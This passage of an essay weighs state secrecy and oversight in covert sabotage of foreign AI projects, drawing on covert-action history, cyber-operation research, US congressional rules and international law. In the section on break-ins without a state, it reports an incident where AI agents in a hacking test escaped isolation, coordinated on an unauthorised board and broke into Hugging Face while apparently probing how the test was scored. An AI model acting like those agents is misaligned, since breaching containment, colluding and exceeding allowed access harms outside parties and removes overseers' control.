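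Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article on why cyber operations fall short of expectations, that hacking relies on secrecy as traditional subversion does. A secret war can continue after it is exposed, but an operation inside someone else's system usually ends when it is discovered, because the victim deletes the malicious code and fixes the vulnerability.

The need for surprise is a good reason to run a clandestine operation, but it doesn't justify hiding the sponsor once the engineers have found the damage or the project can no longer recover, because surprise no longer helps the agency. Officials may also want to use the same method again, but they can keep a method secret without concealing who used it.

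British officials ran into this difference after the Second World War. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018), an article on how deniable covert action really is, cites a cabinet secretary who complained that wartime deniability had only needed to protect agents for a short while, whereas in peacetime the government had to be able to deny its sponsorship for far longer. The government did not need this extra time to achieve surprise.

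### Protecting sources

The insider who altered the training code may still work at the laboratory. If her government learns what she did, she could go to prison or be killed, and she may be in danger for the rest of her life. A flaw in the laboratory's software is harder to keep secret for long. Maschmeyer observes that an agency that exploits a flaw risks losing it, because victims and other potential targets can then repair it.

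An agency can often protect both by admitting the sabotage and withholding how it gained access. But an admission can start a hunt for a traitor that would not happen if engineers thought the run had failed by itself. Security officers who know that a particular country was responsible will question everyone with access, probably starting with staff who have relatives or former employers there, and some of those people will be innocent. This risk is probably the strongest of the five reasons for secrecy, and it can justify years of silence about a single case.

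Governments apply secrecy selectively, though. When journalists asked Tony Blair in 2006 about British spying in Moscow, he joked that his government never commented on intelligence matters "except when we want to, obviously". Cormac and Aldrich describe how unnamed American officials, probably with White House approval, fed the press details of the classified drone programme in Yemen. The stories gave the public minimal information and were meant to build support for the strikes. Meanwhile, watchdog groups struggled to get the programme's internal procedures, estimates of collateral damage and legal reasoning. If officials can safely release the flattering parts of a secret, they should have to explain why releasing the unflattering parts would endanger anyone.

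### Letting the target avoid retaliation

The political scientist Austin Carson argues that rival governments sometimes share an interest in keeping an attack secret even when both know who carried it out. If the attack became public, the attacked country's leaders would come under pressure to respond, and each response could lead to a larger one. Carson calls this shared pretence "tacit collusion", and his main example is the secret air war in Korea. Cormac and Aldrich add a case from February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. Washington and Moscow avoided a crisis partly by not acknowledging what had happened.

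For this purpose the state only has to withhold its official admission. In the 1960s, when Britain was fighting undeclared wars in Yemen and against Indonesia, its officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, nobody would suspect Britain, or at worst nobody could prove its involvement. In a deniable operation, Britain's involvement was probable and some evidence might point to it, but ministers judged that they could still deny it in public. Egypt's President Nasser, the target in Yemen, knew enough about the British effort to send the people running it a Christmas card.

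Refusing to comment can work as well as denying involvement. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria and did not take responsibility, though Cormac and Aldrich report that the strike was also meant as a warning to Iran, which had to be able to guess who had carried it out. Israel formally acknowledged the strike in 2018, when doing so no longer carried much risk of war.

Avoiding escalation is a serious reason for secrecy, since a war between nuclear powers would be worse than almost any loss of accountability. But secrecy helps only if the target also wants to avoid escalation. A government that thinks it has lost its only chance to avoid domination by a rival may prefer a public confrontation. It may also retaliate in secret by damaging the saboteur's laboratories, and the two countries could then trade attacks for years without either public knowing why its AI projects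 kept failing.

Governments keep sabotage secret from an adversary's security services to preserve surprise and protect sources. To avoid escalation, they keep it secret from voters, including their own, who might demand a response. But those voters are entitled to judge the operation, and they might instead demand that the government stop. Avoiding escalation is therefore a reason to delay disclosure, and it becomes less convincing with every year in which neither side shows any sign of wanting to fight.

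### Avoiding an open breach of law

Another political scientist, Michael Poznansky, explains some covert action as a way of "feigning compliance" with international law. A state that breaks the rule against intervening in other countries' affairs by sabotaging a foreign laboratory can still claim to respect the rule if it hides its role. Cormac and Aldrich similarly report that states find it hard to arm foreign fighters openly for fear of breaching the same rule.

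Admitting illegality can still do harm after the laboratory recovers or the insider retires, so this reason for secrecy has no obvious end date. It also leads more easily to lying. Refusing to comment may be enough to calm a crisis, but a state that wants others to believe it obeys the law will be tempted to deny any involvement. The British definition of a deniable operation gives the House of Commons and the United Nations as examples of where ministers might deny their part, so the planners had considered misleading Parliament in advance.

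Hiding the illegality of sabotage does not help the sabotage succeed. It protects the state from the consequences of its choice, so a judge should not count it as an operational need. The best defence of hiding it is that openly breaking the law would do more harm, because other governments would treat it as permission, whereas a state that hides its breach at least concedes that the act is wrong. But if the operation is exposed, other governments learn both that the state broke the law and that its assurances about the law were worthless. The defence therefore holds only if such operations usually stay secret, and historically they have a poor record of doing so.

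### Concealing what AI can soon do

Suppose an agency announced that it had ruined a training run because a new method was about to let AI systems do research without human help. Laboratories everywhere would learn that a well-informed intelligence service thought the method would work, and some would try it.

This worry is specific to AI, and the literature on AI races helps show how much it justifies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the beliefs that lead people to think their country should race to build AI at least as capable as the best humans in all cognitive work. These include that such systems are feasible soon, that whoever controls them could dominate everyone else, and that a rival is already trying to build them. An official account of the sabotage could support all three. The paper also counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks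 of AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the belief in racing with a table of payoffs. Two states each get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. They reject this as a description of the real situation, partly because a state can influence whether its opponent races. If they are right, a government has to consider how its announcements will affect other governments' plans, and keeping a dangerous method secret could be one way to avoid starting a race.

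The need to keep a dangerous method from competitors justifies secrecy only about the method. A government could still disclose that the project had let AI systems direct their own development without human approval, which would describe the danger while giving competitors little technical help. Even this would reveal that the government thought such a project was possible, so it might reasonably wait some months before disclosing it. Once other researchers have found the method themselves, secrecy no longer protects it and only deprives them of a warning.

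The agency's own country also knows the project's method, since its spies had to study the project to sabotage it. If laboratories at home then start using the method, the secrecy has protected a commercial or military lead. Anyone reviewing the operation should ask who received the agency's technical reports.

### How well covert operations have worked

Secrecy has costs of its own, and an operation that fails and comes out anyway may leave the state worse off than if it had done nothing. The best figures concern attempts to replace foreign governments. Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, studied American attempts during the Cold War for her book *Covert Regime Change* (2018), using archives and documents released at her request. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of reviews of the book, report her main counts:

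| American attempts at regime change, 1947–1989 | Covert | Overt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 64 | 6 |
| Share that succeeded | 39% (25 of 64) | 66% |

The overt rate comes from only four successes in six attempts, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 96 per cent, which easily includes the covert rate. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of secrecy because, on O'Rourke's account, governments are more willing to accept the burdens of open action when success matters more to them, and open operations use more troops and preparation.

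Covert operations against hostile governments in the Soviet camp failed 18 times in a row, until the American-backed side came to power in Afghanistan. Attempts to prevent future threats or to keep control of a region succeeded about half the time, and the easiest targets were weak, democratic allies. *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, an article O'Rourke co-wrote, later gave a success rate of only about one in ten for backing local dissidents. A rival with a leading AI project would be among the hard targets.

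States that survived an attempt were also considerably more likely to clash militarily with the United States over the following decade than states it had left alone. States where the attempt succeeded were no less likely to do so than those left alone. This may be partly because Washington targeted governments with which it was already heading for conflict.

One of the reviewers, Ryan Grauer, was puzzled that the United States persisted with a method that kept failing. Joshua Rovner suggests in his introduction that leaders may gamble on long shots when they expect to escape the blame. O'Rourke's own explanation is that covert methods lower the chance of success moderately and the cost dramatically. The arithmetic is easy to follow with invented values and her success rates. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a government, that an open intervention costs 80 and that a covert one costs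 20:

- Open: 0.66 × 100 − 80 = −14
- Covert: 0.39 × 100 − 20 = 19

The government picks the method that fails three times in five. If the covert attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would reduce its value by 40, that value falls to 19 − 0.60 × 40 = −5, and the government should use neither method. The choice therefore depends heavily on the estimated chance of exposure, which officials have reason to set too low. According to the publisher's summary of O'Rourke's book, most of the operations failed to stay covert.

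Cormac and Aldrich go further and argue that many large operations were hardly secret. Several American newspapers described the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, and files from the former Soviet bloc show that Soviet intelligence knew about many supposedly secret Western operations. Leaders kept ordering them partly because it was useful to look tough. After the Bay of Pigs landing failed, President Kennedy was astonished to find his approval rating at 82 per cent. In *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, Duffield (2024) similarly explains such half-open operations by the stories about threats that governments tell the audiences their power depends on.

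If a secret is mainly for show, officials cannot defend it as an operational need. But sabotage of an AI project might succeed more often than these cases suggest. An agency can ruin a computation without an army of exiles, and a disappointing model, unlike a coup, does not lead people to ask who was behind it. Historians also cannot count undiscovered operations, and Cormac and Aldrich accept that some exist. The figures are good evidence that officials overrate covert action, but weaker evidence of how often sabotaging a laboratory would succeed.

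### What secrecy costs a cyber operation

Maschmeyer's work is closer to the AI case. He argues that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation has its first effects, intensity is how badly it damages each target and how many targets it reaches, and control is the operator's command of the system and of what happens to it. Improving one tends to reduce the other two, and an operator can maximise at most two at once.

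Much of this comes from the need to stay hidden. To avoid being noticed, hackers have to spend months learning how a system works. They make mistakes if they hurry, and each additional machine they enter raises the chance that somebody will find them.

He tested the theory on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine, using interviews with Ukrainian experts, leaked Russian documents and technical reports. Two attacks from 2017 are easy to compare because they shared most of their code. The hackers built the first, NotPetya, in six months and let it spread automatically. They spent twelve months on the second, BadRabbit, giving it reversible encryption and a manual method of spreading. It reached only about 200 targets, most of them in Russia, and caused brief disruption. Ukraine's cyber police blamed criminals. The added control and secrecy left the operation with almost no strategic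 effect.

The evidence comes from one attacker in one conflict, and Maschmeyer had no access to the Kremlin's reasoning. Healey (2022) objected that the verdict of limited usefulness ignores several key factors. A commentary in the defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that American cyber operations take weeks or months because of how the military organised its cyber force, not because the technology requires it. If so, better organisation might ease the trade-off somewhat.

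The trade-off between speed, intensity and control would still be a problem for anybody planning to stop an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI research could speed up so much that a rival has little time to react, so the saboteur needs speed. The sabotage also needs intensity, because a small disruption would only delay the run, and control, because the same data centre may serve hospitals. Maschmeyer (2022) replied to Healey that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent, and stopping an AI project would be both. In his original article he allowed that nuclear-armed rivals such as the United States and China might accept the poor odds because open force would be worse. He added that even then, cyber operations would probably matter only if the two were closely matched and neither was growing exponentially.

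According to a paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, American cyber operations against North Korea's missile programme failed to halt it but showed what the United States could do and avoided escalation. Officials could call that a success or a failure depending on which aim they chose to mention.

### What secrecy did for Stuxnet

Advocates of covert sabotage most often have in mind Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The worm spread far beyond the enrichment plant, apparently by accident, and the operation's secrecy ended when a small antivirus company in Belarus, which had no part in the dispute, detected it on 17 June 2010.

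It took longer to learn who had built the worm. In June 2012 David Sanger reported in the *New York Times*, citing current and former officials involved in the programme, that the United States and Israel had built it together. Neither government has formally acknowledged doing so. By his account, the designers wanted the centrifuges to fail in ways that Iranian engineers would blame on bad parts or their own incompetence. A saboteur of an AI project would try to deceive its engineers in the same way.

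Stuxnet's effect is still in dispute. Sanger reported that officials in the Obama administration believed they had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, while other experts were sceptical because Iran's enrichment had recovered. The political scientist Jon Lindsay took the case as evidence of the limits of cyber warfare in a 2013 study that Maschmeyer cites. Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because the officials who claim success have never had to publish their evidence or say what they were trying to achieve. Whether a two-year delay would be a good result depends on whether diplomats used the time and whether the sabotage persuaded Iran to build more centrifuges.

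Secrecy gave the operation time to work and spared both governments from having to defend it. The need for surprise ended in June 2010, and soon anyone could study the worm's code. Protecting a person inside the plant might explain a much longer silence about how the worm got in, and fear of escalation might explain some years of refusing to comment. Neither reason easily explains why the two governments still have not said what rule they were following, more than sixteen years later. Companies in other countries that found the worm on their computers could not name anyone who owed them an apology.

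### Failures without a saboteur and break-ins without a state

The owners of a damaged centrifuge plant can at least tell that something is wrong. Sabotage is harder for AI laboratories to detect, because a sabotaged training run can look like one that gave disappointing results for ordinary reasons, and investigation would help less than one might expect.

Suppose that laboratories around the world attempt 100 large runs in a year. Foreign agencies ruin 2 of them, and about 20 of the other 98 fail by themselves. If investigators recognise 90 per cent of real sabotage and wrongly report sabotage in 10 per cent of ordinary failures, they will report about 1.8 real cases and 2 false ones. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how even careful investigators could be wrong in about half of their sabotage reports when real attacks are much rarer than ordinary failures.

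A government's reputation for covert action makes such mistakes more likely. Cormac and Aldrich describe rumours in occupied Iraq that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers to make Iraqis look bad, and that it had paid looters to steal hospital equipment. People found these stories believable because of what the agency had done elsewhere. Engineers abroad would probably be as quick to suspect a state known for sabotaging AI projects.

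The opposite mistake also became possible in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, intruders broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out during a hacking test. In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

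An investigator who assumed a human sponsor would have been badly mistaken. The attack involved hundreds of coordinated intruders, which might suggest a state, but its apparent purpose was not one any intelligence agency would have. The incident also fits Maschmeyer's trade-off, because the agents worked quickly and on a large scale while the people responsible for them had lost control.

Both companies were American, so nobody had to decide whether to treat the break-in as a hostile act by a foreign government. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have had evidence pointing to American computers for about a week while the American government knew nothing about the break-in. An American denial would have been true, but it would have sounded just like the denial of a covert operation. If Washington had a policy of never commenting on sabotage, it would have had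 to break that policy to clear itself.

Cormac and Aldrich wrote in 2018 that leaks, satellite images and investigative journalists were making deniability harder to maintain. Runaway AI agents make deniability easier, because a state whose saboteurs are caught inside a foreign laboratory's network can now say that a company's test went wrong. The claim would not be absurd, and the victim could check it only if the company opened its records.

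Within about six weeks of the attack, OpenAI and outside investigators had published reports that showed Hugging Face and everyone else who was responsible and why the agents had acted. If an agency had been behind the break-in, officials would have had reasons to stop that inquiry, and other laboratories would have had to guess whether they were facing a foreign government or a badly contained test.

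## Checking whether secret oversight at home can replace public review

Officials who don't want a public inquiry into sabotage can offer a private one. Legislators, judges or inspectors with security clearances hear the facts, and everyone else relies on them to object if something is wrong. The government owes its citizens reasons, and this arrangement might be enough if the overseer used the information much as they would have. Six questions help to show whether a particular overseer can do that:

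1. Is it independent of the people who want the operation?
2. What do those people have to tell it, and can it find out what they leave out?
3. Does it learn of the operation while there is still time to object?
4. Can it stop the operation?
5. Can it judge a technical claim, such as a forecast that an unfinished model will soon run its own research?
6. Can it ever tell the public what it found?

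The United States is a good test case for whether secret oversight can replace public review, because Congress has written detailed rules on covert action and presidents have a record of getting around them.

### How Congress came to hear about covert action

Barry's *Managing Covert Political Action* compares two American operations in Chile. In 1964 the CIA spent about $3 million to help Eduardo Frei defeat Salvador Allende in the presidential election. A committee of officials from several departments approved the spending, and it refused money from American businessmen as "neither a secure nor an honorable way of doing business". The CIA also rejected a Chilean proposal for a coup if Allende won. After Allende came first in the 1970 election, President Nixon ordered the CIA to help organise a military coup and to keep the State and Defense Departments out of it. Nobody told the review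 committee or Congress. The CIA's analysts had concluded that the United States had no vital interests in Chile and that an Allende government would not significantly alter the world balance of power.

Review inside the government restrained the CIA in 1964 but not in 1970, because the president decided whether to use it. An outside overseer who had read the analysts' assessment could have asked him why he wanted to act when his own analysts doubted the danger. Anyone overseeing sabotage should ask for the analyses that cast doubt on the danger, since officials will supply the alarming ones without being asked.

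Congress was not asking such questions. Small subcommittees had overseen the CIA since the late 1940s, and Senator Richard Russell had urged his colleagues to "take some matters on faith". Genevieve Lester and Frank Jones describe this history in a chapter of Miller, Regan and Walsh's *National Security Intelligence and Ethics* (2022). In September 1974 newspapers exposed the CIA's work against Allende, and Congress responded with the Hughes–Ryan Amendment, part of a foreign aid bill. The CIA could now undertake covert action only if the president found it important to national security and reported that finding to Congress. The government could still deny an operation to foreigners, but presidents could no longer plausibly claim not to have known about it.

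That December the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had been spying illegally on Americans, and the Senate set up the Church Committee. In 15 months the committee uncovered assassination plots, coup attempts and election meddling, often with no record of who had approved them. Both houses then created permanent intelligence committees, and a 1980 law required the agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed".

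### What the president must now report

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* currently requires the president to determine that an operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must put this finding in writing, within 48 hours of the decision if there is no time to do so beforehand. The finding cannot approve something that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any American statute. It must name the agencies taking part and state whether outsiders will be involved. The president must report it in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation begins, and the agencies must hand over their legal reasoning if a committee asks for it.

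These are serious requirements for a sabotage plan, but they have serious exceptions. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only eight people, the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. He must give his reasons in writing, and after 180 days he must either give the other committee members access or explain why not. Since a large training run may take about three months, an agency could plan its sabotage, carry it out and see the results before those members learned anything beyond a general description. The statute also provides for cases in which the president gives no prior notice, as long as he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay.

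The eight leaders can do little with what they learn in a briefing. Mary DeRosa, a former White House lawyer, explains in her chapter on Congress in Miller and colleagues that they may not discuss it with other members and sometimes not even with senior staff. They can't ask an engineer whether the agency's forecast makes sense or persuade colleagues to cut the funding. But officials can use the briefing against them. When the press exposed a controversial programme under George W. Bush, his officials cited such briefings, and Congress's failure to act on them, as proof that Congress had approved.

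An operation can start without the approval of even the full committees, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a summary of the neighbouring provisions. But Congress can refuse to fund it, and Senator John Warner, who served on the Senate committee, wrote in 1989 that oversight had blocked some covert actions and terminated others. So the committees have influence, but it depends on early notice and on a president who cares what they think.

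Two further gaps matter for AI sabotage. First, the president reports programmes, and one programme may include many operations, so a finding about "slowing dangerous AI projects" might cover a dozen laboratories. He must also report any significant new undertaking, including one that could seriously damage diplomatic relations if exposed. Crippling another great power's leading project would surely qualify, but the president himself decides which undertakings meet that test. Second, the executive branch reads the ban on breaking American statutes as leaving it free to break international law that Congress has not written into domestic law, including the rule against intervening in other states' affairs. A committee could therefore hear, correctly, that a sabotage operation was legal under American law even though it violated the target country's rights.

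### Whether a committee could judge the danger

Legislators rarely have intelligence experience when they join the intelligence committees, and members of the House committee may serve only six years. Their staff know much more, but many staff members used to work for the agencies. On most subjects Congress can consult companies, academics and campaigners, but on a secret operation the agency is almost its only source. Senator Ron Wyden has said that a member can become "something more like an ambassador" for the intelligence agencies than a vigorous overseer.

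Secret oversight is especially hard for AI projects because the people best able to assess an unfinished model work for AI laboratories, and an engineer at an American company has a commercial interest in a foreign rival being judged dangerous. A committee could retain cleared specialists with no stake in the industry, perhaps from universities or national laboratories, and ask them to argue against the agency's forecast.

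The committee should also record how often the agency's forecasts prove right. Once the agency has ruined a training run, nobody can learn whether the finished model would have been dangerous, so the committee can test only forecasts about projects the agency left alone. Suppose the agency gave each of ten such projects an 80 per cent chance of passing the danger threshold within six months. If the forecasts were sound, about eight should have passed. If the projects were also independent of each other, the chance of four or fewer passing would be less than 1 per cent. So if only four passed, the committee would have good grounds to distrust the agency's next forecast, even if its members knew nothing about how to train a model.

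### The military route

The armed forces can also attack foreign computers, and the rules for them are looser. American law excludes traditional military activities from the definition of covert action, and Congress has extended that exclusion to military operations in cyberspace. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* has its own duty to notify Congress:

| | Covert action | Military cyber operation |
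|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The president, in a written finding | The president or the defense secretary |
| Who hears of it | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | The armed services and appropriations committees |
| When | Before it starts, with exceptions | Within 48 hours after it |
| Which operations count | All of them | Those that officials rate as at least medium on one of several measures, or that the secretary chooses to include |

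The measures include damage to bystanders, political retaliation, the intelligence the operation would gain or lose, and detection "when detection is not intended". Sabotage that the target would probably mistake for an engineering failure scores low on retaliation and detection. If the officials planning it also expected little harm to bystanders and little effect on intelligence, they might not have to report it. The reporting duty is therefore least likely to apply to the operations that are hardest to discover by other means.

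The deadline for notice is also a problem because it falls 48 hours after an operation. Sabotage of a training run might consist of small changes over many weeks, and officials could argue that it had not yet ended. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that the rule will not affect oversight of some operations that prepare for later attacks. Planting code in a foreign data centre for possible use is this kind of preparation.

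A government could choose between the two routes according to which committees it wanted to inform. Watford (2023), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, argues that military activities and intelligence collection are hard to tell apart in cyberspace, though the label determines the powers and reporting duties. A legislator judging a sabotage operation should ask who chose the label and whether the committees on the other route would have learned more.

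### Iran–Contra

The worst failure of the reformed system came in the mid-1980s. Members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff and the CIA secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help freeing American hostages in Lebanon, and the council staff passed some of the proceeds through a private organisation to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The sale broke the law on arms exports, and Congress had specifically prohibited spending money on the Contras. The administration reported neither operation. When members of Congress asked the national security adviser and his deputy about rumours concerning Nicaragua, neither mentioned the private organisation.

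Reagan signed a finding on 17 January 1986 that authorised secret missile transfers to Iran. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that several months later William Casey, the director of central intelligence, signed an agreement with the Senate committee's leaders. In it, he promised to tell the committee before any operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time. While the senators were negotiating this agreement, the government was already hiding the Iran arms operation from them.

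A finding must now mention outside participants, including the sort of private organisation that the staff used. But this rule helps only if officials write an honest finding. Someone determined to sabotage a foreign AI laboratory without telling Congress could ask a friendly company to do it with its own money and put nothing in writing.

Political scientists sometimes distinguish overseers who patrol, looking for trouble themselves, from those who wait for somebody to set off a fire alarm. Alarms work well when the people harmed know they have been harmed and can complain. The victims of sabotage are abroad and may blame their own engineers, so a committee has to patrol. To do that, it needs access to budgets, contracts and junior staff as well as briefings from the people in charge.

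### Britain, and states without an independent legislature

British law does not define covert action. Mitt Regan and Michele Poole, who compare the two countries in Miller and colleagues, describe a system that depends much more on ministers. The Foreign Office must approve an operation, and the National Security Council, a cabinet committee under the prime minister, may also consider it. This makes a politician responsible and has probably encouraged caution. But ministers are judging their own government's plans, and the public knows little about how they do it.

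Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reviews operations only afterwards. Malcolm Rifkind, its former chairman, thought advance briefings would give members "responsibility without power". How Bush's officials used secret briefings suggests he had a point. Regan and Poole reply that Congress has no formal veto either, yet its members sometimes change an operation by objecting in private. On sabotage I side with them, because a later review can do little for a laboratory whose work is already ruined.

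The British committee also has trouble getting information. During its inquiry into drone strikes in Syria that killed British citizens, the government withheld material the committee sought on targeting and estimates of civilian harm, because it considered these subjects outside the inquiry's scope. The committee does not oversee the special forces, which take part in covert operations. The government can be slow to re-form the committee after elections, and Britain went without it for almost 12 months between 2015 and the end of 2017. Its chair belonged to the prime minister's party for 21 of 25 years, whereas the chair of the US House committee belonged to the president's party only 32 per cent of the time. An opposition chair has more reason to look for mistakes, though partisanship has also stopped the House committee from working properly.

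In a state without an independent legislature, a commission of the ruling party might do well on some of the six questions. It could hear about a sabotage plan early, call in the country's best engineers and cancel the plan the same day, which is more than either Congress or Parliament can do. But its members would owe their positions to the leaders who wanted the operation, and they could not publish criticism. People outside would not know whether the commission met. Formal independence isn't sufficient, though, since most of Russell's colleagues chose not to question the CIA for a quarter of a century, although they were free to.

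### Who else can stand in for the public

*Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020) accepts that Congress, the courts and leakers provide only limited checks on secrecy. Courts are especially weak here. The American government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case. *Chamber of Secrets* (Murphy, 2025) argues that the Supreme Court, in ruling against the torture survivor Abu Zubaydah, in effect announced that judges will not review some of the executive's claims at all. A foreign engineer would have to discover the sabotage, identify who was responsible and find a court willing to hear her before she reached that obstacle.

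Deeks, a law professor, proposes that technology companies, American states and cities, and foreign allies also act as surrogates for the public. The executive branch needs their help with security operations, they understand the targets, and some of them control the relevant systems. They also have their own reasons to insist on accuracy and legality. According to Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, they can, unlike leakers, object without revealing classified information.

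Companies and allies could be important checks on a sabotage operation. An agency might need a cloud provider to open an account that a foreign laboratory rents, or an ally to let an attack pass through its networks. The provider's engineers could tell the agency that it had misunderstood what the laboratory was doing, a mistake that a congressional committee might well miss. An ally could ask for the legal basis, since its own officials might be liable. Either could refuse to help. States and cities would have a much smaller role, though a mayor whose hospitals depend on a local data centre might want to know about the risk of reprisals.

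But these surrogates may have their own reasons to support the operation. An AI company might welcome damage to a competitor, and an ally might share the fear that drives the operation or want a favour in return. None of them represents the people whose work the agency would ruin. Deeks also concedes that surrogates can check the executive only while it needs their cooperation. An agency that can get into the laboratory without help can avoid this check.

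Officials can also impose some discipline on themselves. Deeks (2019) argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* that they should give reasons even when no outsider will read them, because this improves decisions and constrains the people making them. The audiences she has in mind include later administrations, allies and "a notional public that would judge the reasoning if it became known". The CIA's covert action review group already had a similar practice. Barry reports that it asked whether a proposal was consistent with American law and values and whether it would "make sense to the American people".

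This is close to Kant's publicity test but weaker in two ways. The imagined public is American, so the group could approve a plan that no foreigner could accept. The people who answer on that public's behalf also belong to the agency that wants to carry out the plan. Still, a written argument is harder to revise afterward than a memory of a meeting.

Deeks has since turned to AI used in national security, which she calls a "double black box" because people struggle to see how the systems reach their results and the government hides what it does with them. Lawfare's *The Double Black Box*, a podcast episode about her work, covers the strain this puts on Congress, the courts and officials inside the executive. An agency seeking to sabotage a foreign AI project might rely on its own AI system to conclude that the foreign model was dangerous, and then neither the official signing the request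 nor the legislator reviewing it could explain the conclusion. An overseer should treat such a conclusion as a lead to check, not as proof.

### Publishing the file later

Gutmann and Thompson's account of secrecy relies on publishing the rules and hiding the cases, but they thought citizens could also hold officials to account afterwards, which they called retrospective accountability. One of their examples is the US Federal Reserve, which discussed interest rates in closed meetings and released summaries some weeks later. Another is the unmarked police car, whose route stays secret although citizens can debate the policy beforehand and examine the results afterwards.

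In both cases people can see that something has happened. With sabotage they may never find out, so disclosure must be required even if no one requests it. Late disclosure also weakens the penalty. Israel took more than ten years to acknowledge its strike on the Syrian reactor, and after that long many of the officials responsible will have left office.

Officials have good reasons not to confess any earlier. In *Secrets and Lies*, Chesterman (2007) criticises the lawyer Oren Gross's proposal that officials who break the law in a crisis should admit it openly and let the public approve or condemn them. He points out that the admission would amount to a confession in any later proceedings. He also doubts that elections could settle the matter, since it makes little sense to treat the Republican victory in 2004 as approval of reported abuses and the Democratic victory in 2006 as a demand for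 prosecutions. Journalists and lawsuits started much of the public debate about the Bush administration's methods, with little help from the administration.

A disclosure rule for sabotage would therefore have to prevent the people who ordered the operation from deciding when it is disclosed. When they approved it, they would deposit the forecast, the legal reasoning and any dissenting analysis with an independent body. That body would publish the file after, say, four years, or sooner if the laboratory discovered the sabotage. The agency would have to persuade the body to withhold anything that still endangered a source. After four years, some of the officials would probably still have careers that disclosure could damage.

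Such a rule would expose bad forecasts, changed stories and an agency that passed the rival's methods to domestic companies. The engineers would also learn that their design had not failed, which would be useful even if late. But the rule would not help anyone during the operation, and it would miss whatever officials left out of the file. Congress has published uncomfortable findings, but slowly. The Senate committee began investigating the CIA's interrogation programme in 2009, finished its 7,000-page report in 2012 and obtained approval to release an edited summary only in 2014.

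### Leaks

When officials won't disclose an operation and the committees can't, someone may leak it. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar argues that judges and legislators are poorly placed to catch abuses of secrecy because they depend on the executive for information. Leaks are effective because leakers don't have this handicap, but that doesn't make leaks legitimate. Leakers are unelected, and they may have partisan motives or see only part of the case. Sagar would excuse an unauthorised disclosure only under certain conditions, including that it reveals a real abuse of authority, rests on clear evidence and doesn't disproportionately harm public safety.

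A sabotage operation would make those conditions hard to meet. An official who knew that the agency had lied to Congress could prove it with a document. One who merely doubted the forecast might be wrong, and would probably lack the technical material to prove her case. If she spoke before the operation, she would warn the laboratory and could endanger the insider helping the agency. Speaking afterward would be much safer, but too late to prevent the damage. Very few people would know about the operation in any case, and the agency would have picked them partly for their discretion.

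Leaks still have one advantage over every official check because the president can't decide whether they happen. Congress passed the Hughes–Ryan Amendment after newspapers revealed what the CIA did in Chile, and the Senate created the Church Committee after another newspaper story. If Congress punished every leak about sabotage, however careful, it would cut off the kind of information that led it to set up its own oversight.

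## Checking what must be disclosed to other states

Congress, Parliament and leakers may eventually tell a state's own citizens about sabotage, but none of them answers to the government whose project was damaged. That government and its neighbours have to rely on international law, which sometimes requires disclosure. What a state must disclose, to whom and when depends on which legal category the operation falls into.

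### Four legal categories

| Category | When it applies | What the acting state must say |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | The damage is comparable to that of a military attack, such as a destroyed data centre | No statement makes it lawful. It needs a justification, normally self-defence or Security Council approval |
| Unlawful intervention | The state coerces another over a matter the other has a right to decide | No statement makes it lawful, though the state may afterwards owe an acknowledgement or apology |
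| Countermeasure | A normally unlawful act, short of force, answers a breach by the target and aims to end it | A demand that the target comply, then notice and an offer to negotiate |
| Self-defence | Force answers an armed attack | An immediate report to the UN Security Council |

Use of force and unlawful intervention are wrongs, while countermeasures and self-defence justify acts that would otherwise be wrongs. If an agency corrupts a training run without causing physical damage, most governments would probably call it intervention. France and the Netherlands have said since 2019 that a cyber operation without physical damage might count as force if its effects were grave enough.

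A saboteur will struggle to justify the operation legally, because a project under construction is not an armed attack and breaks no rule unless its owner has accepted one that forbids it. The International Court of Justice made a related finding in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), usually called Nicaragua v. United States. It found that international law does not limit how heavily a sovereign state may arm itself, except through rules that the state has accepted. A government that disables a project merely because it would make a rival strong therefore has no legal justification.

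Deeks (2016), in *Intelligence Agencies and International Law*, reports that states have historically treated international law's limits on what they may do in each other's territory as inapplicable to intelligence operations, and have chosen their targets by national interest. A response to her article, *Pragmatism and Principle*, points out that international law is much less neutral about physical power exercised on another state's territory than about spying. Sabotage through a network is hard to class as either, since no agent crosses the border but the effects on the target are more like those of physical interference than those of a stolen file.

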